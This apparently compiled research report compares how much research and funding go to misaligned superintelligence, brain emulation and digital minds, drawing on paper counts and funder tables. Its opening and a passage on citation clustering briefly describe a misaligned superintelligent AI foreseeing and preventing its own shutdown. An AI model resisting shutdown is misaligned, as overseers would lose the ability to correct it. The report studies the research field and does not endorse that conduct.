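# Which long-term AI futures get research attention and funding, and how perceived threat affects the choice

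## The futures compared and the ways to measure attention

Advanced AI could lead to several very different long-term futures, and researchers, donors and the public give them very unequal attention. Most of the effort goes to the danger that AI systems far more capable than people will escape human control. A few hundred specialists work on computer models of whole brains. Fewer still study whether computer systems could have experiences, and what humans would owe them if they did. Part of the gap may be sensible, since the futures differ in how likely they are and in how much anyone can do about them now. Part of it may come from fear, because warnings about hostile machines hold people's attention more than brain scanning does.

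There are three separate questions about attention: how people divide it, why they divide it that way, and how they should divide it. Counting can answer the first. It can't settle the second, because several causes could produce the same counts, and the third depends on values as well as facts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that AI risk takes up far too large a share of the people thinking seriously about the future. His complaint is about how attention should be divided, so someone could agree with him on every head count and still reject it. Similarly, a small field is not necessarily a neglected one, because donors use "neglectedness" to mean how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance, which counts don't measure.

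### Three futures

Artificial superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It would be misaligned if it pursued goals that its developers or users did not intend. Operators can switch off a weak system that has the wrong goals, but a superintelligent one could foresee the attempt and prevent it. Writers on the subject usually class misaligned superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of comparable size. Global catastrophic risk covers death or severe loss on a worldwide scale, including disasters from which humanity would recover. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the academic literature that uses these two terms. Most of the AI documents it covers concern extinction, though a substantial number deal with nearer harms or with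 the ethics of digital minds.

A whole-brain emulation, also called an uploaded mind, is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain from a detailed scan. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write that a simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. Building an emulation requires recording the activity of a living brain, mapping the connections between its neurons (a complete map is called a connectome), and fitting a model to both kinds of data. Their threshold for a "whole" brain is at least 95% of its neurons across 95% of its volume. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of single neurons that completely in any animal's brain.

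If engineers ever emulated a human brain, the result would be much like a person running as software. In *Whole brain emulation*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours expects that such digital people would bring rapid economic growth. Because they would not age or die, they could also keep one set of values fixed for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian regime. Yet the organisation sees possible advantages over other kinds of AI. Emulations might keep human motives, and researchers would almost certainly emulate a worm before a human, so society would get some warning.

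In the remaining future, humans share the world with large numbers of digital minds, which are computer systems, either AI or emulations, that might have experiences or interests of their own. Part of the worry is that people might mistreat them. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin recount earlier work by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which argues that digital minds could come to outnumber humans within a short time because software can be copied quickly. If those minds can suffer, the amount of suffering could grow just as fast.

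How likely digital minds are depends heavily on the definition. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience and with a potential for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. The median expert gave a 73% chance that such a system will ever exist, 50% by 2050 and 20% by 2030. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, sets aside the question of experience and looks for five observable traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. He scores each trait from one to three and squares the total because he thinks the traits reinforce one another, so a system with ten points counts as about twice as "minded" as one with seven. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions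 of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

Shiller's estimate of hundreds of millions of digital minds within a few years does not contradict the experts' 20% chance of even one by 2030, because Shiller's definition does not require feeling. A virtual companion with a steady personality and a good memory could qualify even if it felt nothing. Caviola and Saad acknowledge a selection problem in the expert sample, since people who think digital minds are plausible or important were probably more willing to take part.

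The three futures also overlap. An emulation that has experiences is a digital mind, and the median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey gave an 88% chance that some brain simulation could in principle have them, against 70% for machine-learning systems. An emulation could also become superintelligent, since its owners could copy it or run it faster than any biological brain, although 80,000 Hours thinks other forms of AI may surpass it. And a misaligned superintelligence might have experiences. A paper on the rights of emulated people therefore belongs to two subjects. Counting each paper under only one subject will undercount others, and this will distort the totals for smaller subjects most.

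### Four measures of attention

Attention can mean a share of papers, people, money or public discussion. These four measures can give different results, and each can be misleading for different reasons.

Papers are the easiest to count, because anyone can search a database for a phrase, but the results include irrelevant papers and leave out relevant ones. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They linked documents that cite the same references, dropped those with almost no links to the rest, and read through the resulting clusters. Some clusters had nothing to do with the subject, such as those in which "existential risk" referred to a patient's illness. Jehn and colleagues kept 1,105 documents, less than a third of those found, and even these include papers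 that mention catastrophe only in passing. They also point out that the research relevant to such risks is much larger than the research that uses these terms.

The number of people working on brain emulation depends on who is counted. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are actively dedicated to its direct aims. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion document from the same project, says that everyone focused specifically on emulation would fit in "a single workshop room", which suggests a smaller number. 80,000 Hours knows of nobody working full time on whether people should pursue emulation. These statements could all be true because they describe different groups: people who build the tools, people who aim at emulation itself, and people who ask whether it is a good goal.

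Head counts for AI safety research, meaning work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, have the same problem. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate, based on company staffing, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). Counts that start from a list of organisations tend to miss university researchers who do relevant work under another name, and to include employees of safety organisations who work on something else.

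Funding figures look more exact, but a common fault is counting the same dollar twice when one funder pays another. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a charity that operates a grants platform, has separate entries for Manifund and for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes some of its grants through Manifund. In 2025 that fund granted $1.75 million through the platform, which could be counted in both totals. Manifund warns readers about such double counting but says it should not change the overall picture. That is surely right for total AI safety funding, since the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million that year, but a repeat of the same size could greatly change the total for a subject that receives only a few million dollars.

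A worse problem is that funding labels can cover work with different aims. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation on Manifund's list, counts the welfare of AI systems among its AI safety interests, so an unknown part of its $30 million for 2025 may have gone to digital minds. The confusion is bigger for emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts "total global funding for basic neuroscience" at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, in a passage about how small the emulation field is. Shared among fewer than 500 people, that would be more than a million dollars each per year, which does not fit a field that relies on small academic grants. Most of the sum must have paid for neuroscience with other aims, so it should not count as emulation funding, even though emulation researchers may well use the results.

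Public discussion covers news stories, political debate, books and talk online. It is the loosest of the four measures, and its volume is a poor guide to what people believe. When Caviola and Saad wrote in 2025, they knew of no government with a plan for digital minds and only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had publicly acknowledged the possibility of creating them. Yet in a survey they cite, the US public's median estimate of when AI with subjective experience becomes as likely as not was 2050, the same year that AI researchers gave. So people give an opinion when asked about a subject that hardly anyone in public life brings up, though it is hard to know whether they had thought about it before.

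### The threat hypothesis

The hypothesis is that scenarios people perceive as more threatening get more attention than their likelihood and tractability explain, where tractability means how much progress extra work could bring. If this is right, more threatening scenarios should get a larger share of attention than likelihood and tractability alone would predict, and less threatening ones a smaller share. The simpler claim that frightening futures get more attention is too weak to test, since a future may frighten people because it really is likely and severe, and in that case the attention needs no special explanation.

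Perceived threat has four parts: how likely people think the harm is, how severe, how near in time, and whether a hostile agent is behind it. Likelihood is the weakest part of the test, because perceived likelihood can differ from actual likelihood, which nobody knows for any of these futures. The best substitute is forecasts from experts who chose to work on the subject. The hostile agent may be the most useful part, because the three futures differ clearly on it. A misaligned superintelligence works against people. In the digital-minds future, the machines may be the victims of humans who neglect or mistreat them. Emulations fall in between, since people can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel", as 80,000 Hours puts it, and a copied person might be too.

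There is also good reason to expect the opposite effect. Jehn and colleagues describe the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's argument that people respond weakly to risks they have never experienced, and that an enormous loss of life moves them less than the detailed story of one death. No one has lived through any of the futures compared here. If Wiener is right, extreme severity may barely increase a scenario's share of attention, and may even numb people to it.

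The hypothesis would be weakened if a frightening scenario drew little attention even though experts thought it likely and open to useful work. It would also be weakened if a field grew while perceived threat stayed the same, because a donor appeared or the technology began to sell. Alarm might also repel researchers instead of attracting them, and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines atom by atom, helps to test this. The competition between extinction warnings and complaints about AI's present harms offers evidence on whether a frightening subject takes public attention away from others. In every case, threat can be the cause only if alarm came before attention, because attention can also produce fear when a field with staff and money publishes warnings.

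### Rival explanations

Other causes, such as technical feasibility, could produce much the same division of attention. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make progress, and brain emulation offers few quick wins. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Caviola and Saad's experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to support experience in principle, but gave them a median chance of only 15% of being the first digital minds, compared with 50% for machine-learning systems. People who find emulation plausible may still neglect it because it is hard to build, without feeling any less threatened by it.

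Expected date is closely related and complicates the test, because nearness is also part of perceived threat. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, reports that Hanson expected human-level AI to take a century or perhaps several, and suspects that this explains much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. Two people can fear the same event equally and still disagree about whether to work on it this decade. Separating date from threat would require a scenario that people expect soon but do not find frightening. Digital minds, at least as Shiller defines them, come close to meeting both conditions.

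Commercial value may also affect which futures get attention. Companies are spending heavily on machine learning because they can sell it, and their products give safety researchers something to study. No comparable market exists for emulated brains. But in Olson's account, companies invest very little in safety roles compared with what they spend on making systems more powerful. Commercial value may influence which future gets built more than which gets studied, and those could be different futures.

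Research costs vary enormously. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, for mapping the wiring of one mouse brain: $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced connections. Automated methods have since reduced the error rate about tenfold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so the cost should be falling. Even so, emulating an insect brain would probably cost more than $100 million. A philosopher writing about digital minds needs only a salary and a library. If cost determined how many people work on each future, the welfare of digital minds should have attracted far more people than emulation, but it has attracted fewer. Cost therefore cannot explain the whole ordering, though it may explain why emulation is a small field.

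Scientific respectability is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from perceived threat. The emulation researchers concede that their subject sounds like science fiction to most people, and a young scientist may avoid it for that reason alone. Caviola and Saad collected a similar reason from their experts, the "sci-fi penalty", which holds that a population of a billion or a trillion digital minds should be judged less probable because it sounds crazy. This may be a fair argument about likelihood, but it shows that respectability can also affect how people judge threat. A person who dismisses a future as absurd will neither fear it nor want to study it, and an observer cannot easily tell which reaction came first.

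## What published research covers

AI is the largest subject in the academic literature on global catastrophic risk, and AI safety has grown very quickly among the papers accepted by large machine-learning conferences. Both sets of papers are suited to counting, but nobody designed the counts to compare superintelligence, emulation and digital minds, so the totals mean little unless readers know which papers they include.

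### Sorting papers by what they cite

Jehn and colleagues grouped their 3,437 documents by subject using bibliographic coupling, which links documents that cite the same works. Suppose one paper argues that a superintelligent AI would stop people from switching it off, and another proposes rules for AI companies. They may have few words in common, but the method links them if both cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the same article on machine goals. A paper on growing food without sunlight that cites neither work would not be linked to them.

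Almost everyone in a field cites a few famous works, so sharing one is weak evidence that two papers belong together. Jehn and colleagues therefore divided the weight of each shared reference by the number of times it occurs in the whole collection. If 200 documents cite *Superintelligence*, sharing it adds only 1/200 to the link between two papers, whereas sharing the article on machine goals adds 1/2 if no other documents cite it.

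A program then grouped the documents by the strength of these links. The researchers described each group separately before they agreed on names, and dropped eleven groups that were irrelevant or had very few relevant documents. An anonymous referee of Jehn and colleagues' paper thought the method was sound but pointed out that another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results, because so much of the method depends on judgement.

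Ten clusters remained. Five cover particular dangers or technologies: AI, climate change, pandemics, biotechnology, and threats to the food supply. The other five cover the field's founding texts, governance, risk management, the psychology of reasoning about risk, and transhumanism, the view that people should use science to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

AI is the largest subject, with climate change a close second. Around a quarter of each year's documents are about AI, and it also comes up in nearly all the other clusters. Total output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. A separate bibliography of papers that researchers tagged by hand shows the same rise.

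The number of AI papers seems to have grown mostly because the whole field grew. Jehn and colleagues write that the emphasis on AI has intensified over time, but the main changes they report in the clusters' shares are in other topics: governance shrank, pandemics jumped in 2020, and food security appeared in 2015.

Jehn and colleagues also trace the emphasis on AI to the field's early years, and another referee objected to this. The 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk" has one paragraph on AI, and the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* has one chapter on it, with much more on nuclear and natural dangers. The referee thought the focus on AI came later, as people studied the subject more. If so, the field did not simply inherit its fear of AI from its founders. In the published review, Jehn and colleagues concede the point about the 2002 paper but maintain that much of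 the early work using the term gave AI a great deal of attention.

### A pandemic and a missing war

In 2020 the number of new documents fell, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Pandemic papers increased, while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers set aside other subjects to work on COVID-19, and that some did this work outside academia, which would explain why the total fell. This is the clearest sign in the data of crowding out, where one subject's gain causes another's loss, and it was triggered by a threat that had become real and near. It fits the threat hypothesis, but researchers may have switched because the pandemic created urgent practical work in which they could be useful.

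Nuclear war does not fit nearly as well. It is severe, it could happen tomorrow, and hostile agents would cause it, yet it has no cluster of its own. Both diplomats and scientists pay attention to it. Jehn and colleagues cite a search of the United Nations digital library in which 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war, and scientists have simulated its effects on the climate and harvests. But nuclear researchers have had their own field since 1945, so they did not need vocabulary introduced in the 2000s, and they mostly cite each other.

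Research on asteroids and on ecosystem collapse is missing too. Jehn and colleagues think research on ecosystem collapse may be missing for the same reason, which is that a large community was already studying it before anyone spoke of global catastrophic risk. Dangers that people began to discuss only in the last two decades, such as AI, are more likely to be labelled global catastrophic risks. AI's quarter of the literature is therefore a share of what one community writes, not of all research on how civilisation might end.

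That community is small and concentrated. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications. About three-quarters of all authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. A handful of people wrote most of the documents in the food-security cluster and, to a lesser degree, the founding texts, so a count of papers can overstate how many people work on a subject. Jehn and one co-author work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, one of the main institutions behind the food-security papers. Their review's call for more research on subjects other than AI is reasonable given the evidence, but their employer would stand to gain from it.

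### Where emulation and digital minds went

The main theme of the transhumanism cluster is moral enhancement, the biological modification of people to make them behave better. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2010 that this could reduce catastrophic risk, since human psychology underlies many of the dangers, and several papers in the cluster reply to them or build on their argument. Other papers examine whether longer lives would raise the risk by increasing the population, or whether genetic engineering could help the species survive. One proposes building AI systems that have moral value and could carry on after human extinction. None of the papers that Jehn and colleagues describe in this cluster is about brain emulation, though work on uploading minds would seem to fit there.

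The AI cluster includes papers on digital minds. Among them are an essay by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and a 2021 literature review by Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis, who found that most scholars accept the possibility in principle. Several others argue against treating AI systems as legal persons. These papers all count toward AI's quarter of the literature, as do papers by authors who think the danger from AI is overstated, so only part of that quarter expresses alarm about superintelligence.

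We can infer little about how many emulation papers exist from the absence of emulation in Jehn and colleagues' collection. They searched for two phrases that both contain the word "risk", and a neuroscientist who regards emulation as a scientific goal has no reason to use either. We also can't use the collection to test the threat hypothesis across the three futures, because a paper generally gets in only if its author mentions a threat.

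The data on AI research also have gaps. About half of the documents the search found had no links to the main group, sometimes because the catalogue lacked their reference lists. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk was among them, so it appears in no cluster. Much technical work on advanced AI appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 attempt to gather this research, which found only a small fraction of it in ordinary academic outlets. They downloaded their own data in July 2024, too early to include most of the research that followed the spread of chatbots.

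### AI safety at the machine-learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at peer-reviewed conferences, the best known of which are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers accepted by these three from 2019 onwards used a language model to label each paper from its title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

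In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: the same three, a general AI conference, three on language processing and three on the ethics of AI. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the year's papers) to 1,282 (6.4%). The number jumped from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. In 2025 safety overtook AI ethics, which had stayed between 5% and 7% of papers throughout.

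Both classifications divide safety into subfields. The largest is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Alignment training means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and red-teaming means attacking it to find its faults. Scalable oversight covers ways for people to supervise systems on tasks they cannot easily check. Control aims to prevent harm from a model even if it has bad goals, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

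| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
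| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

Most of this work is about models that already exist. Silva and Oduro count 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk combined, or 1.3% of the safety total. They conclude that the catastrophes behind the field's public case are almost absent from its reviewed papers. That goes a little far, since someone who studies a model's internals may hope to detect hidden goals in a much stronger one without saying so in the abstract. Still, there is a large gap between the public case and the papers' stated subjects. Of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, a few dozen concern misaligned superintelligence if judged by stated subject, and about two thousand if judged by possible motive.

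The figures for agent foundations are more informative, because this theory concerns very capable goal-seeking systems in general and does not require a chatbot to experiment on. Silva and Oduro report that its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and they describe it as having almost disappeared. Those shares represent about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The number of papers stayed about the same while safety research as a whole grew 38-fold, and the growth went to subjects such as red-teaming and safeguards, for which researchers need a deployed model to attack or protect.

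This pattern favours the explanation that researchers go where they can make progress. If fear of superintelligence had been enough to attract researchers, at least some should have taken up the theory of superintelligent agents. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because theorists may prefer to publish on forums, in which case conference papers would not show any growth in the field.

Most of the newcomers came from outside established safety organisations. In the classification of three conferences, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a visible link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available full texts had one. The search missed perhaps a tenth of such links, too few to change this result. Money from safety donors may have helped to start the field, but most recent authors seem to have taken up the subject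 without it. Paper counts do not show whether they were alarmed by AI or simply interested in the faults of a new kind of software.

### Racial harm and the boundary of safety

Silva and Oduro counted these papers to see whether research on racial harm would spread as safety research did. This research grew from 17 papers in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but stayed at 5–7% of AI ethics research. The collection includes 254 papers that focus on race. Of those 254, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all papers in the collection, and 30 appeared at the four machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none mentions Black communities.

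Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this follows from the definitions, because the language model was instructed to classify social bias as ethics in most cases. But where a paper is published and how its abstract is worded do not depend on that label. Only three of the 254 papers describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, even though some of them study harm caused by safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that penalise speakers of African American English.

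Silva and Oduro explain the divide by arguing that the field calls a harm a catastrophe or a mere bias depending on who suffers it. The counts show that the two kinds of research are published in different places, but they can't establish why. For example, researchers may send a paper on discrimination to an ethics conference because the reviewers there know the subject.

The comparison also poses a problem for the threat hypothesis. Racial harm from AI already happens, so it is more certain and nearer than a takeover by superintelligence, yet research on it has grown much more slowly than safety research. Likelihood and nearness therefore can't explain why safety research has grown faster. If fear drives the growth at all, the difference might come from the severity of a takeover or the presence of a hostile agent.

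### Why the totals disagree

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences. They put AI safety at 9% of papers in 2022 and about 12% in 2025, nearly twice Silva and Oduro's figure for 2025.

The choice of conferences explains little of this. Silva and Oduro's figure for 2025 is 6.4% with or without the three ethics conferences, and the other seven overlap heavily with those Chalkidis and Søgaard searched.

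The definition of safety makes a far bigger difference. Chalkidis and Søgaard count hate speech, discrimination and factual errors as safety topics, and the two largest groups in their results pair misinformation with factuality and discrimination with hate speech. Silva and Oduro place most of that work under ethics or reliability, and reserve "safety" for misalignment, misuse, loss of control and similar dangers in highly capable systems. They also checked their labels against 1,882 papers that Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier classified as safety under a broad definition. Silva and Oduro's first pass classified only 27% of these as safety, almost a third as reliability and another third as general machine learning.

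The classification methods also contribute to the difference. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for words such as "safe", "harm" and "risk", which can match unrelated papers. In statistics, for example, "risk" can mean the average error of a prediction. With thousands of papers, they could not check the matches by hand, so they narrowed some of the search terms. Silva and Oduro had a language model screen every abstract generously, then had a second model read the papers that passed, with stricter instructions. The second reading removed almost a third of the safety papers and lowered each year's share by roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Without it, the share for 2025 would have been about 8%.

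Both methods leave some doubt. When Silva and Oduro repeated the work on samples with a model from another developer, the two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first reading and 85% in the second, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Silva and Oduro's main models and the model used in the classification of three conferences all came from DeepSeek, so the similar results of the two counts are not fully independent.

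The measured growth in safety's share also depends on the definition. The share rose by only about a third in three years on the keyword count, because work on fairness and factual accuracy was already common in 2022. It rose roughly thirteenfold in five years on Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. The narrower series is better evidence that researchers suddenly became worried about dangerous AI, since much of the work in the keyword count concerns ordinary faults in products.

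The counts look more alike for the least-studied topics. One classification has two papers on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection, and the other has one, which may be among those two. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten on threats to people's thinking and mental health. Over the whole period from 2022, they found two on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Newspapers have covered both addiction and deskilling widely, so the topics that machine-learning researchers rarely study evidently include familiar ones.

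The figures for AI welfare are probably too low, though. In both classifications, a paper could count as AI welfare only if the model had already labelled it as safety, so a paper on tests for machine consciousness could have ended up under another heading. Philosophers also do much of the work on digital minds, and they rarely publish at machine-learning conferences.

### Counting emulation and superintelligence together

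None of these four counts compares research on emulation with research on superintelligence. The conference classifications have no category for either, though they have subfields that relate more or less closely to superintelligence. A paper that models an insect's connectome would most likely fall under general machine learning.

A fair comparison would need a database that covers neuroscience and philosophy as well as computer science. It would also need to include preprints and forum posts, where much of the work on AI appears. The search terms should be neutral names for the futures, with "whole-brain emulation" and "mind uploading" for one and "superintelligence" for the other. Each paper should be allowed more than one label because the futures overlap. Researchers would also have to check a sample of results for each subject by hand, because a search term that works well for one subject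 may return a lot of irrelevant material for another.

The hardest decision is how closely a paper must relate to a future to be counted. Many connectome papers would help to build an emulation, though their authors may be interested in disease, and researchers who only want a better chatbot may write interpretability papers that would help to supervise a superintelligence. Each future therefore needs two totals, one for papers that discuss it by name and one for papers whose results could contribute to it. In Silva and Oduro's data, the 2,182 papers on safety in general outnumber the 28 on catastrophic dangers by almost eighty to one. Comparing the broad total for one future with the narrow total for another could give almost any ratio.

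The same readers could also test the threat hypothesis by recording each abstract's year and whether it presents its subject as a danger, an opportunity or neither. That would show whether papers presenting a danger came before a field grew or only afterwards.

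## Misaligned superintelligence: from marginal concern to funded field

In 2014 two small institutes did almost all the work on the danger of misaligned superintelligence, spending $1.75 million between them. In 2026 thirteen funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety, roughly a thousand times as much. Most of the growth came in the last two years, and its timing offers some evidence about whether fear increased the funding.

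The two sums measure different things, though. The 2014 figure covers organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, while the 2026 figure covers whatever donors call AI safety, including defences against people misusing AI and training courses for newcomers. The funders don't publish a breakdown, so the recent totals are best read as an upper limit on their funding for work on misaligned superintelligence.

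### Two institutes, a book and a conference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California was founded in 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. MIRI worked on a narrow technical agenda that had little to do with deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, while FHI mostly studied long-run strategy. The figure for their combined spending in 2014 comes from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on AI Impacts that totals the budgets of organisations in the field by year.

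Nick Bostrom, who directed FHI, set out the danger at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts dates the field's rapid growth from this book. But Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists other highlights from 2014, including the founding of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, and public attention to AI safety from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

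FLI held its first conference in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015, where leading AI researchers discussed the technology's future (Future of Life Institute, *January 2015 newsletter*, 2015). Many researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial. Musk attended, and by 15 January he had pledged FLI $10 million for research grants, more than five times what the two institutes had spent in 2014. Most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge existential risk research centre that Musk advised.

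Spending on the field nearly doubled in 2015, to $3.28 million, mostly because MIRI grew and a few company researchers took up the subject. Musk's money does not explain this rise. AI Impacts assumes that FLI grant winners spent nothing until 2016, because universities take months to pass money on. Spending doubled again in 2016, to $6.56 million, and more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety. Part of this second rise is higher pay. The estimate counts each company researcher at $300,000 a year, so a person who left a thinly funded non-profit for OpenAI could be counted as costing about ten times as much without doing more work.

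Open Philanthropy, the donor that came to dominate the field, entered at about the same time. It took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025 and mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff had first done a brief study, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and thought it plausible that machines would be able to do most or all human mental work this century. In August 2015 it gave FLI $1.2 million, according to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*.

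The foundation went much further in 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* justified the choice by the three criteria the foundation applied to every cause, rating the subject extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. By October the foundation had given the subject about $7.5 million, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of that, $5.5 million went to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell at Berkeley. That grant, meant to last several years, nearly equalled the whole field's spending for 2016.

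### Windfalls and a crash

For most of the next decade, growth was steady and fairly slow. Annual giving by the main AI safety funds rose by about $13 million a year on average between 2014 and 2024. Some of the money went to field-building, which means training, fellowships, events and new organisations intended to enlarge a research field. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted $250,000 to a summer programme that a few students ran on the side. The programme, now called MATS, started with five fellows and now trains around 100 in each cohort, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

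The largest swings in funding came from cryptocurrency. In 2021 FLI received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, and an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November. Yearly funding totals usually omit the donation to FLI, and Manifund counted only $7.08 million in grants from FLI for 2025.

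| Year | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---:|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Spending by organisations working on risk from superintelligence |
| 2015 | $3.28m | As for 2014 |
| 2016 | $6.56m | As for 2014 |
| 2017 | $10.5m | As for 2014, but a forecast |
| 2023 | about $80m | AI safety grants by three large funds |
| 2024 | about $210m | Coefficient's AI safety, security and field-building grants, plus all grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
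| 2025 | about $566m | Grants by eight funders |
| 2026 | about $1,850m | Sums that thirteen funders expect to give |

The increase from 2023 to 2024 is much smaller than it looks. The 2023 figure includes $46 million from Open Philanthropy, based on a fairly narrow definition of AI safety. The foundation reports $168 million for 2024, but that total includes security and field-building. Of that, $46 million went to technical AI safety, so its support for research may hardly have increased that year.

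According to the foundation's own figures, technical AI safety grants more than tripled to $157 million in 2025, and the broader total more than doubled to $351 million.

### Who is paying in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's November 2026 bulletin has the fullest list of philanthropic funders. The sums below are in millions of dollars, and a dash means no figure is available.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Source of the money, or role |
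|---|---:|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Adviser to wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Swiss foundation |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, with Moskovitz from 2026 |
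| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Joint fund that began in 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors; aims at urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Training organisation that now makes grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | German investor Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Online grants platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |
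| **Sum** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient's $409 million combines two of its funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more generally ($85.0 million). Neither matches the $351 million that Coefficient itself reports for 2025, partly because its public database omits some grants. The scope of the 2026 figure is also unclear. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, but in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building, and reports its biosecurity grants separately (more than $150 million so far that year). The $1 billion is probably for AI, since Coefficient should know its own budget.

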